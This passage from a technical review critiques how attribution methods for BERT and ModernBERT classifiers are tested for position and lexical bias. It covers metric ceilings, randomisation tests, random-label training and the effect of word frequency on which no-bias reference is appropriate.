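| 20 (positions, or marks in unique-punctuation) | 0.083 | 0.019 | 0.92 |
| 3 (types in noun-det-period) | 0.027 | 0.006 | 0.68 |
| 2 (types in period-comma) | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.56 |

The same raw score therefore means different things for different numbers of categories. With two token types, a Bias-agg of 0.30 corresponds to a split of about 83 to 17. With 20 positions, it could mean that one position has 31 per cent of the picks, about six times an equal share, while the others divide the rest equally. A lexical score in period-comma will tend to be lower than a position score because its maximum is lower, so comparing them does not show which bias is stronger. Most of Kamp and colleagues' comparisons avoid this problem because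 they compare BERT and ModernBERT on the same dataset and the same type of bias.

Dividing each score by its ceiling would give the most extreme preference a score of 1 everywhere, but intermediate scores would still depend on the number of categories. The ceiling also depends on how many tokens are counted per string. If the top five tokens were counted, a method that always ranked the first five positions highest would have a Bias-agg of 0.74. Bias-attr, unlike Bias-agg, can reach 1, because two methods may have no position in common. In the doctoral thesis *Interpreting the Methods that Interpret Language Models* (September 2026), Kamp includes the choice of bias metric among the decisions that affect how reliable explanation methods are.

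### What the randomisation test proves

Kamp and colleagues test whether their Bias-cons values for position could be due to chance. They simulate ten null models that pick positions at random, calculate Bias-cons for the ten, and repeat this a thousand times to see how much the value varies by chance. The p-value is the share of simulated values at least as high as the observed one. The p-value is below 0.05 for all 36 combinations of model, method and dataset, and the effect size averages 3.3, ranging from 1.4 to 7.6.

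Kamp and colleagues expect the simulated values to be close to 0, but if each simulated model picks one position for each of 1,000 strings, the values should centre on the floor of about 0.08. The test is still valid because it compares the observed values with the simulated ones, not with 0. They do not define the effect size, but it is probably the ratio of the observed value to the simulated average. A ratio of 3.3 would put the typical observed distance at about 0.27, roughly in line with the reported averages of 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT. If the effect size were measured in standard deviations of the simulated values, the typical observed distance would be only about 0.10.

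Because the seeds differ by more than sampling noise, at least some runs must have a position preference. Kamp and colleagues also conclude that there is a reproducible pattern across seeds, even if the seeds disagree, but the test does not support that conclusion. If each of the ten runs always picked its own position, different from every other run's, all 45 distances would be 1, about twelve times the floor. The p-value would be as low as the test allows, although no two runs had anything in common. Conversely, if every run picked the first token in 40 per cent of the strings and spread its other picks evenly, Bias-cons would stay at about 0.08 and the test would usually miss this strong shared bias.

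A high Bias-agg does not prove a shared pattern either. In the example with ten different positions, the pooled distribution gives 10 per cent to each of ten positions and nothing to the other ten, so its distance from the uniform reference is 0.56. Ten runs are too few to even out such strong preferences over 20 positions.

A more direct test would keep the 20 shares from each run but shuffle them among the positions, separately for each run, before pooling. Shuffling preserves the strength of each run's preference but removes any agreement between runs. If the real pooled distribution were farther from the uniform reference than almost all of the shuffled ones, the seeds would share a pattern. The same test works for token types. Even with two types, ten runs allow 512 distinct arrangements, enough for a p-value as low as 0.002.

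## What random-token experiments found, and whether the bias belongs to the method or the model

Kamp and colleagues found both position bias and lexical bias in random strings, but the amount of each varied widely between models, datasets and methods. The table gives Bias-agg, the distance of the pooled top-1 tokens from the no-bias reference, averaged over the six attribution methods.

| Dataset | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Lexical, BERT | Lexical, ModernBERT |
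|---|---|---|---|---|
| noun-det-period | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| period-comma | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| unique-punctuation | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The classifiers behind these scores had learned nothing that helped with new strings, as their F1 scores of 0.33 to 0.55 show.

On two datasets, BERT's average position bias is about what it would be if one position held 31 per cent of the top-1 tokens. ModernBERT's 0.06 on unique-punctuation could be sampling noise if the ten runs picked much the same tokens. Some lexical scores are low partly because their maximum possible values are low. On period-comma, a score of 0.06 corresponds to a split of about 57 to 43 between the two marks.

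Position scores varied widely between methods, which the averages don't show. The plain gradient had the highest scores, up to 0.66. A method would reach that score if it picked the same position in about 76 per cent of the strings and spread its other picks evenly, or if it spread all its picks over only seven of the 20 positions. LIME scored only 0.07 for ModernBERT on period-comma. LIME and Integrated Gradients had roughly the most consistent position preferences across seeds. Preferences changed most with the seed for the plain gradient on BERT and, on ModernBERT, for the version of Integrated Gradients that Kamp and colleagues multiply by the input.

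### Why the deletion tests missed the bias

Kamp and colleagues found that neither sufficiency nor comprehensiveness exposed the plain gradient's strong bias on unique-punctuation. Comprehensiveness was between 0.00 and 0.01 for every method on both models, and sufficiency was between −0.07 and 0.00. The plain gradient scored 0.00 on both measures for both models, and several other methods had almost the same scores.

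A classifier whose output hardly varies can easily produce both of these results. If it gives every string a probability of about 0.51, no deletion can lower that probability much, whichever token a method picks. On the usual reading, the results would contradict each other, because the top-1 token would be both enough for the prediction and unnecessary for it. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the two measures cannot detect lexical or position bias when a model has failed to learn its task. They suggest using the measures to check the model instead, since values near 0 correctly indicate that it found no accidental clues in the data.

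Even with a better classifier, a deletion test would still favor some explanation methods over others. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, point out that deleting one token and recording the change in the model's output is itself an attribution method, called leave-one-out. A deletion test therefore measures how closely another method agrees with leave-one-out. They compared three methods on a BERT sentiment classifier and could make any of them score best by choosing whether the test deleted words, replaced them with likely alternatives or replaced them with padding tokens. Each method did best when the test altered the text in a similar way to the method itself.

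### Do the two biases trade off?

Kamp and colleagues report a trade-off in which the model with more of one bias has less of the other. ModernBERT has the higher average lexical bias on all three datasets, and BERT has the higher average position bias on two. On the third, period-comma, the models' average position biases are equal to two decimal places.

Two models are too few to establish a trade-off, because even if the biases were unrelated, there would be a 50% chance that each model would rank higher on one of the two measures. The results on the three datasets are not independent tests, because they all come from the same two pre-trained models. BERT and ModernBERT also differ in their position encodings, tokenizers and pre-training text, and the comparison cannot show which of these matters.

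The design of the data could also produce a trade-off between lexical and position bias. Each mark in unique-punctuation occurs once per string, at a random place, so a method that always picks the hash sign has the highest possible lexical bias and no position bias. The reverse is true of a method that always picks the first token. A strong bias of one kind therefore limits the other. The averages in the table are too low for this limit to matter much, but it could affect a single method with a position score of 0.66.

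The limit does not apply to period-comma, where a full stop can occur many times. A method that always picked the first full stop in the string would have the maximum lexical score of 0.56 and a position score of about 0.74. Kamp and colleagues also conclude, more cautiously, that neither type of bias implies the other, and the results support this conclusion better.

### The argument that the method is at fault

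Kamp and colleagues expect the bias to come from the attribution methods and not from the models, because their data control for word and position. Spelled out, the argument has three steps:

1. The labels are random, so nothing in a string indicates its class.
2. A model trained on these labels therefore relies on no token or position more than on any other.
3. A faithful method would then match the no-bias reference, so any steady preference is the method's error.

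The claim about the labels is true of new strings, but a finite training set contains accidental patterns. For example, the share of full stops at each position will differ between the classes by chance. In period-comma, the largest of these 20 differences will usually exceed two percentage points. A model could learn to use that position, but this would not help it on the test set.

The claim about the model's reliance is the weak point, partly because it could mean either that no token has a large effect on the output or that no token has a larger effect than the others. The comprehensiveness scores support the first reading, since removing the top-1 token changed the probability by at most about 0.01 on average. But the no-bias reference requires equal effects, because attribution methods rank tokens even when the differences are small. If the last token always had an effect of 0.002 and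 the others 0.001, a faithful method would pick it in every string.

Random order makes the positions interchangeable in the data, but the model's position encodings still distinguish them. A difference from the uniform reference could therefore come from the model, the method or both. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) calls this problem the non-identifiability of the source of error.

An explanation of a model can also look strange and be correct. Ju and colleagues trained a BERT model to answer multiple-choice questions about a text, and it got 65.7 per cent right. When they replaced the questions with empty strings, the model gave the same answer in 64.0 per cent of cases. A faithful explanation of many of these answers would give the question little weight, and most readers would think the explanation was wrong.

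### What a model learns from random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that image classifiers can fit completely random labels perfectly, with the same training settings as for the true labels. Each image keeps its random label throughout training, so the network can memorise the labels one by one. To do so, it must use details that distinguish one image from another, which a faithful explanation would highlight.

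Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used such networks to test explanation methods. They shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it reproduced more than 95 per cent of them, and compared its explanations with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a method gives nearly the same explanation for both, it cannot be explaining how images relate to labels. The plain gradient changed substantially and passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because it still highlighted most of a handwritten digit after training on random labels. With gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the signs of the scores changed but the shape of the digit stayed visible. Adebayo and colleagues attribute this to the input, which dominates the product when most of its pixels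 are zero.

Multiplying by the input could similarly favor tokens with larger embeddings in text, but the random-token results do not show this consistently. Integrated Gradients with the extra multiplication had a lexical bias above the six-method average in three of the six model-dataset combinations, equal to it in two and below it in one.

Adebayo and colleagues' label-randomisation test checks only whether explanations change when the labels do. Kamp and colleagues apply a stricter test, comparing the explanations of a random-label model with a uniform reference. Adebayo and colleagues do not assume that a random-label network relies on every pixel equally, and a network that has memorised its training set could hardly do so. The plain gradient can therefore pass the label-randomisation test and still have the highest position scores on random strings. Both results would follow if the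 gradient accurately reflected strong position preferences in the models themselves.

Kamp and colleagues' classifiers probably memorised few of their 8,000 training strings. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, trained BERT to find names in text after randomly changing up to half of the labels. The model quickly learned the general pattern, ignored the wrong labels for several epochs (passes through the training data), and then started to memorise them. Kamp and colleagues trained for five epochs at a learning rate of 0.000005, a twentieth of the rate that Tänzer and colleagues used, so each training step changed their models much less. Accuracy on the training strings would show whether the classifiers memorised them, but F1 scores on test strings cannot, because memorised labels do not help with new strings.

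A model can also memorise examples without losing what it could do before. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models learned arithmetic from examples that included some wrong sums. They first gave the correct answers even to the mislabelled problems, with accuracy near 100 per cent by step 4,000. Later they memorised the wrong answers, but the general mechanism remained. Unlike those models, a classifier trained only on random labels has no correct examples to learn from, so any general behaviour it keeps most likely comes from pre-training.

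Networks trained on random labels can also learn the structure of their inputs. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) proved in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* that, for a simplified case, the first layer's weights come to vary along the same main directions as the data. They also observed this in image networks, and training on random labels sometimes made those networks learn a later task faster. On random strings, this kind of learning could make a model more sensitive to the difference between a full stop and a comma, but it would not favor any position, because all positions have the same mix of tokens. The proof assumes that the initial weights have no preferred direction, which is not true of pre-trained models.

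### Preferences from before fine-tuning

If fine-tuning changed the models only a little, their preferences come mainly from pre-training and the random starting values of the output layer. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) studied a very similar situation in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. They added randomly initialised output layers to BERT and three related pre-trained models and did no further training. They then replaced tokens with the unknown-word token, highest-scoring first, until the predicted class changed. All the attribution methods needed fewer replacements than a random order did. For BERT on sentences from film reviews, SHAP needed about half as many.

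Zafar and colleagues count this as a failure because they expected attributions for an untrained classifier to be no better than random ones. But some tokens still affect the classifier's output more than others, and a faithful method should find them. The result is therefore better evidence against the assumption that the classifier relies on all tokens equally than against the methods.

They also compared the highest-scoring quarter of the tokens between classifiers. They measured overlap by dividing the number of tokens in both sets by the number in at least one, so two random selections would score about 14 per cent.

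| Method | Two trained classifiers with different seeds | Trained and untrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68% | 69% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

Training on a real task hardly changed which tokens the plain gradient ranked highest, while SHAP's top tokens changed a lot. The plain gradient may therefore reflect sensitivities the model had before this training, or it may miss what the model learned from it. Both possibilities are relevant to the plain gradient's high scores on random strings, but only the second would be a fault in the method.

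Pre-trained models also have position preferences. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) examined eight models before training them to search documents and found that the four encoders, including BERT and ModernBERT, mildly favored early text. After training with relevant passages spread evenly over the beginning, middle and end of documents, the models' search quality varied much less with the passage's position. That training rewarded finding relevant content anywhere, whereas random labels provide no signal that would correct a model's earlier preferences. However, BERT's top-1 tokens in random strings tended to fall late rather than early, which Kamp and colleagues interpreted as a preference of the model. Yu and colleagues measured document representations, not classifier output, so their result shows only that the models had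 some position bias before retrieval training.

To measure sufficiency, Kamp and colleagues kept only the token that each method ranked first. ModernBERT's probability for its predicted class rose by an average of 0.07 with Partition SHAP's top token and 0.01 with that of Integrated Gradients. ModernBERT's output therefore depended on which token remained, at least in the unfamiliar case of a one-token string.

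All ten runs start from the same pre-trained model, so a preference they share may correctly describe all of them. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found a similar confounder in another test by Adebayo and colleagues, which compares a trained network with an untrained one. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a method may highlight it for both networks and be right each time. Yona and Greenfeld removed the bottom half of some images and trained a network to recognise which ones were incomplete. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, now gave clearly different explanations for the trained and untrained networks, so its earlier failure may have come from the task.

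### What differences between seeds and methods reveal

The variation between seeds is direct evidence that the models contribute to the position bias. For every method, model and dataset, the position distributions differed across the ten runs by more than sampling noise. A fixed fault in an attribution method, such as always giving the first token the highest score, would produce the same distribution in every run. All the methods except LIME add no randomness of their own, so for those five, only a change in the model can explain the differences.

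The variation across seeds shows only that the models influence where the top-1 tokens fall, not that the explanations are faithful. A method could have a fault whose effect depends on the model's weights, and that effect would also change with the seed. The model's influence was especially large for the plain gradient on BERT, the least consistent method for that model.

Differences between methods are also weaker evidence of faults than they seem. The plain gradient may stand out because it ignores the direction of an effect. In an example sentence that accompanies the *ferret* library, the plain gradient's scores are all positive, while each of the other five methods gives at least one negative score. Its top-1 token is the one to which the output is most sensitive, while the other methods rank first the token that most supports the class.

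An invented classifier for period-comma shows how much this can matter. The classifier always predicts the same class. A full stop in the last position raises its score for that class by 0.09, and a comma there lowers it by 0.09. In every other position, the effects are only 0.01 up or down. The plain gradient always picks the last token, because a change there matters most. A method with signed scores picks the last token when it is a full stop, and otherwise picks a full stop somewhere else. If it breaks ties at random, the results are:

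| Method | Position Bias-agg | Lexical Bias-agg |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.92 | 0 |
| Method with signed scores | 0.45 | 0.56 |

Both methods describe this classifier correctly, although one appears to have only position bias and the other has the maximum lexical bias. Both would also have a high Bias-attr, even though neither adds any bias of its own.

### Is the method that differs most also the most biased?

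Kamp and colleagues found that the method with the highest Bias-attr usually had the highest Bias-agg too. This was true for position bias in all six combinations of model and dataset, and for lexical bias in four of the six. They take this as evidence that unusual explanations are more likely to be wrong.

If the two rankings were unrelated, the same method would come first on both in only one of six cases on average. The probability of four or more matches would be about 0.9 per cent, and the probability of six would be about 0.002 per cent. But the triangle inequality links the two rankings, so some agreement is expected. The six cases also involve only two pre-trained models and the same six methods, so they are not independent.

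The position results for period-comma include two counterexamples. For ModernBERT, LIME was the least biased method (Bias-agg 0.07) but had the second-highest Bias-attr (0.31). For BERT, Integrated Gradients was the least biased (Bias-agg 0.11) and also had the second-highest Bias-attr (0.28). In either case, discarding the two most unusual methods would have removed the least biased method along with the most biased.

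The average position bias on period-comma was 0.31 for both models. LIME's was 0.07 on ModernBERT, so the other five methods averaged about 0.36. By the triangle inequality, LIME's Bias-attr had to be at least 0.29, the difference between those two figures. The corresponding minimum for Integrated Gradients on BERT was 0.24. Both methods differed from the others largely because they were close to the reference and the others were not. An unusual explanation is therefore a warning sign only if most of the other methods are sound, and agreement among them cannot establish that.

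### Separating the method from the model

A researcher could first measure directly how much the model's output depends on each position. In period-comma, this would mean changing one full stop to a comma, or the reverse, recording how much the output changes, and repeating this for every position in many strings. Ju and colleagues' objection still applies, because this is a form of leave-one-out, but the altered string is at least as normal an input for the model as the original. If all positions had equal effects and a method still tended to score the last one highest, the model's sensitivity to single changes could not explain the bias, though effects that depend on several tokens at once still might.

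A firmer answer requires a model whose workings are known. Sundararajan and colleagues state as an axiom that an input must get a score of zero if the model's output does not depend on it. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) applies this idea to images by controlling which regions can influence the output, so any importance a method assigns to the other regions must be an error.

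To test for position bias, the known model could be a program that counts full stops, so that each one has the same effect on the output wherever it appears. If a method still gave higher scores to the full stops near the end, that bias could not come from the model.

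## Why uneven word frequencies complicate comparison with natural text

Equal shares are a sensible no-bias reference for random strings, in which all token types are equally common and unrelated to the label. Natural text meets neither condition. *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech* (Lavi-Rotbain and Arnon, 2023) cites an estimate that 0.3 per cent of English word types account for half of all tokens. A type is a distinct word and a token is one occurrence of it, so "the cat saw the dog" has four types and five tokens. Linguists call this pattern, in which a few words are very common and most are rare, Zipf's law.

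In *Zipfian Whitening*, Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024) put the share of "the" in large English corpora at about 5.9 per cent, some 1.7 million times that of "isotropy". When they drew random words from a list of distinct words, they got words such as "rubato", "skookum" and "hexahedron", while draws from running text gave "the" four times and "of" twice. They found that most methods for studying the geometry of word embeddings implicitly treat all words as equally frequent. A bias score for natural text makes the same assumption if its baseline gives every token an equal share of top-1 rankings.

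### A blind method that looks biased

The lexical prior of a dataset is how often each word or word class occurs in it. Suppose a set of natural sentences consists of 45 per cent function words (such as "the", "of" and "because"), 25 per cent nouns, 18 per cent other content words and 12 per cent punctuation. A method that picks its top-1 token uniformly at random from each sentence will reproduce these shares.

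A uniform reference assigns 25 per cent to each class. The average of the two distributions is (0.35, 0.25, 0.215, 0.185), which gives a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.042 and a distance of 0.20. The highest possible score with four categories is 0.74, so a method with no preference scores more than a quarter of the maximum. The same method scores 0 against a reference with the dataset's own shares.

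The uniform reference can also hide a preference. A method that picks each of the four classes equally often scores 0 against it, even though it picks punctuation about twice as often as punctuation occurs and function words little more than half as often as they occur.

Counting individual words instead of classes makes the problem worse. If 0.3 per cent of the types account for half the tokens, a blind method will be at a distance of at least 0.55 from a reference that gives every type an equal share. The distance is already 0.55 with only two categories, the very common words and all the others, and dividing these further cannot reduce it. A finer count also needs far more data. With 1,000 test texts and 5,000 word types, a method cannot pick most of the types even once, so sampling noise alone would produce a large distance.

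Text length slightly complicates the frequency-weighted reference, which should average a token's share of each text instead of pooling the tokens from all texts. A blind method picks one token per text, so each token in a short text is more likely to be picked. Suppose one text has 10 tokens, another has 40, and each contains one full stop. Full stops make up 4 per cent of all the tokens, but a blind method picks one in 6.25 per cent of cases on average, the mean of 10 and 2.5 per cent.

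### A faithful method that looks biased

A reference weighted by token frequency matches a method that picks tokens at random, but it can penalise a faithful one. Suppose a classifier on a causality task relies heavily on "because", which makes up 0.5 per cent of the tokens but matters most to the prediction in 30 per cent of the texts. A faithful method will rank the word first in 30 per cent of the texts, 60 times its share of the tokens. With only two categories, "because" and everything else, the faithful method lies 0.39 from the frequency-weighted reference and the random method lies at 0, so the better method gets the worse score.

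Kamp and colleagues faced this problem in their natural-text comparison. They trained BERT and ModernBERT to detect causal statements, with F1 scores above 0.98. LIME's top-1 tokens for BERT were mostly causal verbs such as "produce", "increases" and "weaken". Integrated Gradients on ModernBERT also picked some causal verbs, along with punctuation, determiners and topic words such as "climate", "regime" and "emissions". Kamp and colleagues call these other tokens implausible, but the tokens may still be faithful explanations. The texts cover topics including climate change, Russian politics and traffic. If causal sentences are more common in the climate texts, "emissions" is a real clue to the label.

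In texts without causal statements, the methods picked more function words and punctuation. This is hard to count as a bias, because such texts have no causal word to pick. The classifier may predict "not causal" because no such word is present, but an attribution method still has to rank some token first.

### Three candidate references

A uniform reference gives every type or class an equal share, which assumes that all are equally common and equally useful to the model. A frequency-weighted reference gives each class its share of the text, which assumes that every token is equally likely to matter. A model-matched reference gives each class the share of texts in which the model relies most on a token of that class, which assumes that we know what the model relies on.

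The table extends the earlier example with an invented model. In 60 per cent of the texts, this model relies most on a content word other than a noun, typically a causal verb. It relies most on a function word in 20 per cent, a noun in 15 per cent and a punctuation mark in 5 per cent.

| Method | Distance from uniform reference | Distance from frequency-weighted reference | Distance from model-matched reference |
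|---|---|---|---|
| Picks each class equally often | 0 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Picks tokens blindly | 0.20 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Picks what the model relies on | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0 |

The faithful method appears to be the most biased of the three when measured against either the uniform or the frequency-weighted reference. Only the model-matched reference can show whether a method adds bias. But constructing that reference requires already knowing, at least in aggregate, what the attribution method is supposed to find out, and nobody knows this for a classifier trained on ordinary text. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that their uniform reference is valid in a controlled setting and might need adjustment for other tasks.

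### Common words carry more detectable clues

Even if a method has no fault, a word may often rank first because it is common in the test text, because it is informative about the label, or because of how often it occurred in pre-training. These causes are not independent. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, measure the link between a word and a label with a standard test statistic:

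z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences in texts with the label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word and the label were unrelated. With two equally common labels, p₀ is 0.5. A word with a p̂ of 51 per cent has z = 2 if it occurs 10,000 times, because the denominator is then 0.005. If it occurs 100 times, the denominator is 0.05 and z is 0.2. The rarer word would need a p̂ of 60 per cent to reach z = 2.

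Such small imbalances arise easily. Gardner and colleagues model a biased dataset by assuming that its writers discard a share r of the examples in which a word appears with one of the two labels. Among the remaining examples containing that word, the other label's rate rises to 1/(2 − r), so discarding 4 per cent is enough to produce 51 per cent. Collecting more data in the same way preserves the imbalance and makes it easier to detect. With random labels, the expected rate is 50 per cent for every token, so common tokens have no such advantage.

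They applied the test to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). If a word were unrelated to the labels, each label would be expected to account for about 33 per cent of its occurrences. With a strict correction for testing 28,000 words, a word that occurs 100 times counts as linked to a label if about 57 per cent of its occurrences have that label. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, about 36 per cent is enough. The two words with the highest z-scores for "neutral" were "for" and "to".

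Models learn these links. Gardner and colleagues tested an SNLI-trained classifier on one-word inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The predicted probability of the label was 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for the high-z words. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural, and the effect may differ in whole sentences. Still, an explanation that highlights "for" could be correct on this dataset.

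### Frequency in pre-training

Pre-training can affect a word's score even when the word is neither common in the test text nor informative about the label. One way is through the length, or norm, of the word's embedding, which affects its gradient times input score. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, found that the average L2 norm in BERT was 0.95 for the 100 most frequent words, 1.04 for the next 400, 1.22 for ranks 500 to 5,000, and 1.45 for rarer words. If the gradients for a rare word and a very common one had the same length and the same angle to their embeddings, the rare word would score about 1.5 times as high. This would work against the lexical prior, and the two effects could partly cancel in a count of top-1 tokens.

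*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) treats it as established that frequent tokens have smaller norms, but other models show a different pattern. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that norms in four recent language models rise with frequency only up to a turning point, which varies between models. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) reports that norms in OLMo-1B rise with frequency and then fall when the model uses one embedding matrix for both input and output. With a separate input matrix, the norms were still close to their starting values after 20 billion tokens of training. Researchers who suspect that frequency affects norms therefore need to measure the effect in the model they are studying.

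Norms may also matter less than these figures suggest. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) points out that layer normalisation, a step that rescales vectors, makes all token embeddings the same length if the model applies it to them directly. Stretching an embedding then has no effect on the output. Gradient times input measures this effect, so it would be close to 0 for every token, and the ranking would depend on tiny differences. BERT adds a position vector before it normalises, so normalisation only partly removes the effect of stretching a token embedding.

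Normalisation does not remove every effect of frequency. The same paper reports that some attention heads, the components that determine how much tokens influence one another, give more weight to rare tokens, with a rank correlation with frequency as strong as −0.68. This pattern is part of how the model works, so a faithful explanation method should reflect it where it affects the prediction.

Frequency may influence other gradient methods too. *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (2024) reports that tokens more frequent in the training data have smaller aggregated gradient magnitudes, although these gradients come from training, not from explaining a finished model. In *Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives* (2020), Integrated Gradients scores varied most for low-frequency words. Since a top-1 count records only the highest score in each text,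 words with widely varying scores can rank first often even if their average score is no higher. None of these papers measured how much frequency changes the top-1 counts.

### Words that keep to certain positions

Word frequencies also differ between positions, so a preference for certain words can look like a preference for certain positions, and vice versa. Suppose every sentence has 20 tokens, nine of them function words, and 70 per cent of sentences begin with a function word. A method that picks one of the nine function words at random will pick the first token in 7.8 per cent of sentences, compared with 5 per cent if it picked from all 20 tokens at random. A method that always picks the first token will pick a function word 70 per cent of the time, although function words make up only 45 per cent of the text.

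Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, avoided this confounder by sliding a window along each text, so that the same words occupied every position. The effect of position still depended on word class. In four language models that predicted the next word, the importance of function words was more concentrated near the end of the window in most layers, while content words were relatively more important near the start. Applying the same position correction to all words would therefore be wrong for both groups.

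### Earlier findings on natural tasks

In *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, Lai, Cai and Tan (2019) compared the parts of speech of the most important words with those of all words in the test set, counting each word as often as it occurred. They studied two sentiment tasks and the detection of deceptive reviews. Determiners were under-represented among the important words in all three tasks, and adjectives mattered more for sentiment than for deception. The words selected by LIME and SHAP usually had a mix of parts of speech closer to that of the whole test set than the words selected by the models' built-in importance scores, such as the weights of a linear classifier. This does not necessarily make LIME and SHAP better, since a method that picked words at random would, on average, match the test set's mix exactly.

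It is hard to tell whether an explanation method favors certain words, even when the model is simple. In an example from Lai and colleagues, LIME explained a linear classifier's prediction for a restaurant review. The ten words LIME ranked as most important included "the", "and", "be" and "you", none of which was among the ten words with the largest weights in the classifier. LIME may be biased toward function words, but it also normally removes all copies of a word at once. "The" occurs four times in the review and "and" three times, so LIME may have measured several small contributions together. The classifier also returned only a class, which Lai and colleagues converted into probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001. LIME could therefore detect a word's effect only through altered copies of the review in which the predicted class changed.

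Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, compared six explanation methods on one DistilBERT classifier, a smaller relative of BERT. They examined the four highest-scoring tokens in each of 9,842 sentence pairs from e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human highlights. For Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, and Integrated Gradients multiplied by the input, about 10 per cent of these tokens were punctuation, a preference that the other three methods did not share. Word classes differed significantly between the two groups of methods in 25 of 36 statistical comparisons, but there were no significant differences within the groups.

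They suspect that the methods themselves cause the preference for punctuation, because a pair normally has two full stops whatever its label. But the tests compare the methods only with one another, not with how often punctuation occurs in the text. An average pair has 24.4 tokens, so a method that picked tokens at random would choose a full stop about 8 per cent of the time. The three methods may have picked punctuation little more often than that, in which case the other methods depart from the text's word frequencies by avoiding punctuation.

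Another of their results is consistent with this reading for Integrated Gradients. They shuffled each method's scores within each pair and measured how well the original and shuffled versions agreed, on a scale from 0.5 (complete disagreement) to 1. Integrated Gradients agreed slightly more with its own shuffled version (0.60) than with the other methods (0.58 to 0.59). This is partly because the procedure selects about seven tokens per pair for Integrated Gradients, more than for the other five methods. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens explain the punctuation differently, suggesting that some methods find the approximate location of a signal and highlight a full stop that happens to be nearby. They leave open whether location or the token itself matters.

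The share of stop words among the top tokens is similarly hard to interpret. It was 40 per cent for Integrated Gradients in this study but 10 per cent in an earlier study of question answering. The different tasks may explain the gap, but so may differences in how often stop words appear in the texts.

### Partial remedies

The e-SNLI study also includes a comparison that largely avoids the lexical prior. It covers 1,963 noun phrases that consist of a determiner and a noun, so each method chooses between two adjacent words, one of each class. The plain gradient selected the noun in 1,951 of these phrases, and gradient times input selected the determiner in 899 of those 1,951. Word frequency in the test text cannot explain this difference. But the noun is usually more informative about the content and always comes second, so the comparison does not establish which method misrepresents the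 model.

Comparing words within one class, such as nouns, removes some grammatical differences but leaves the uneven frequencies. Lavi-Rotbain and Arnon found that nouns, verbs, adjectives and prepositions each have a similarly skewed frequency distribution in speech to young children, and cite the same finding for adult speech. Words in the same class can also differ in how informative they are. For example, "because" and "although" are both conjunctions, but only "because" signals a cause.

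Another option is to compare words of equal frequency, such as "because" and an equally common word. These words may still differ in how informative they are, unless the task makes all words equally useful. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used such a task. A language model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to produce D. Because any token can fill any place, they could draw the tokens from four frequency bands, or at their natural rates as a control, without changing the task.

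The explanations in this experiment were circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a behavior. The circuits differed between frequency bands and were larger for rare tokens. But connections specific to one band also helped with the others, and a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in the four largest of five models. The explanations therefore changed with word frequency, although the tests found no reliable sign that the computation did. Attribution scores, which rate individual tokens, could vary with frequency in the same misleading way, but the experiment did not test them.

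Researchers can also edit the texts to weaken the link between single words and labels. Gardner and colleagues examined an edited version of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, in which somewhat less than half of the edits had changed the answer. Almost no single word still had a detectable link with the answer. In edited film reviews, where every edit reversed the label, the links were as strong as before. Even successful editing does not remove the lexical prior or the influence of pre-training, and combinations of words can still help predict the label.

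A cruder correction divides each score by the word's frequency, as *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) does with Integrated Gradients to find words that trigger defensive responses. With the frequencies that Yokoi and colleagues give, "the" would need an original score 1.7 million times that of "isotropy" to outrank it after this correction. The correction is useful for listing unusual content words, but it assumes that common words don't matter, so it would replace any bias toward common words with a strong bias toward rare ones.

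A permutation test avoids this assumption by shuffling the scores among the tokens of each text, recounting the top-1 tokens and repeating this many times. The shuffled counts give the frequency-weighted reference directly and account for text length and sampling noise. If the real counts fall outside the range of the shuffled counts, the scores depend on the words or on something that varies with them, such as position. But a faithful method would also produce counts outside this range on any task where certain words affect the model's output, so the test cannot distinguish a bias in the method from a correct explanation.

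Kamp and colleagues measured only position bias on their causal texts, whose sentences they reordered without changing the words. They described the words that the methods picked but did not calculate a lexical bias score.

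## Controlling position in natural text by moving the same words

Uneven word frequencies distort a count of positions only when different positions hold different words, as in ordinary sentences. If each word appears equally often in every position, the distortion disappears, no matter how much more common some words are than others.

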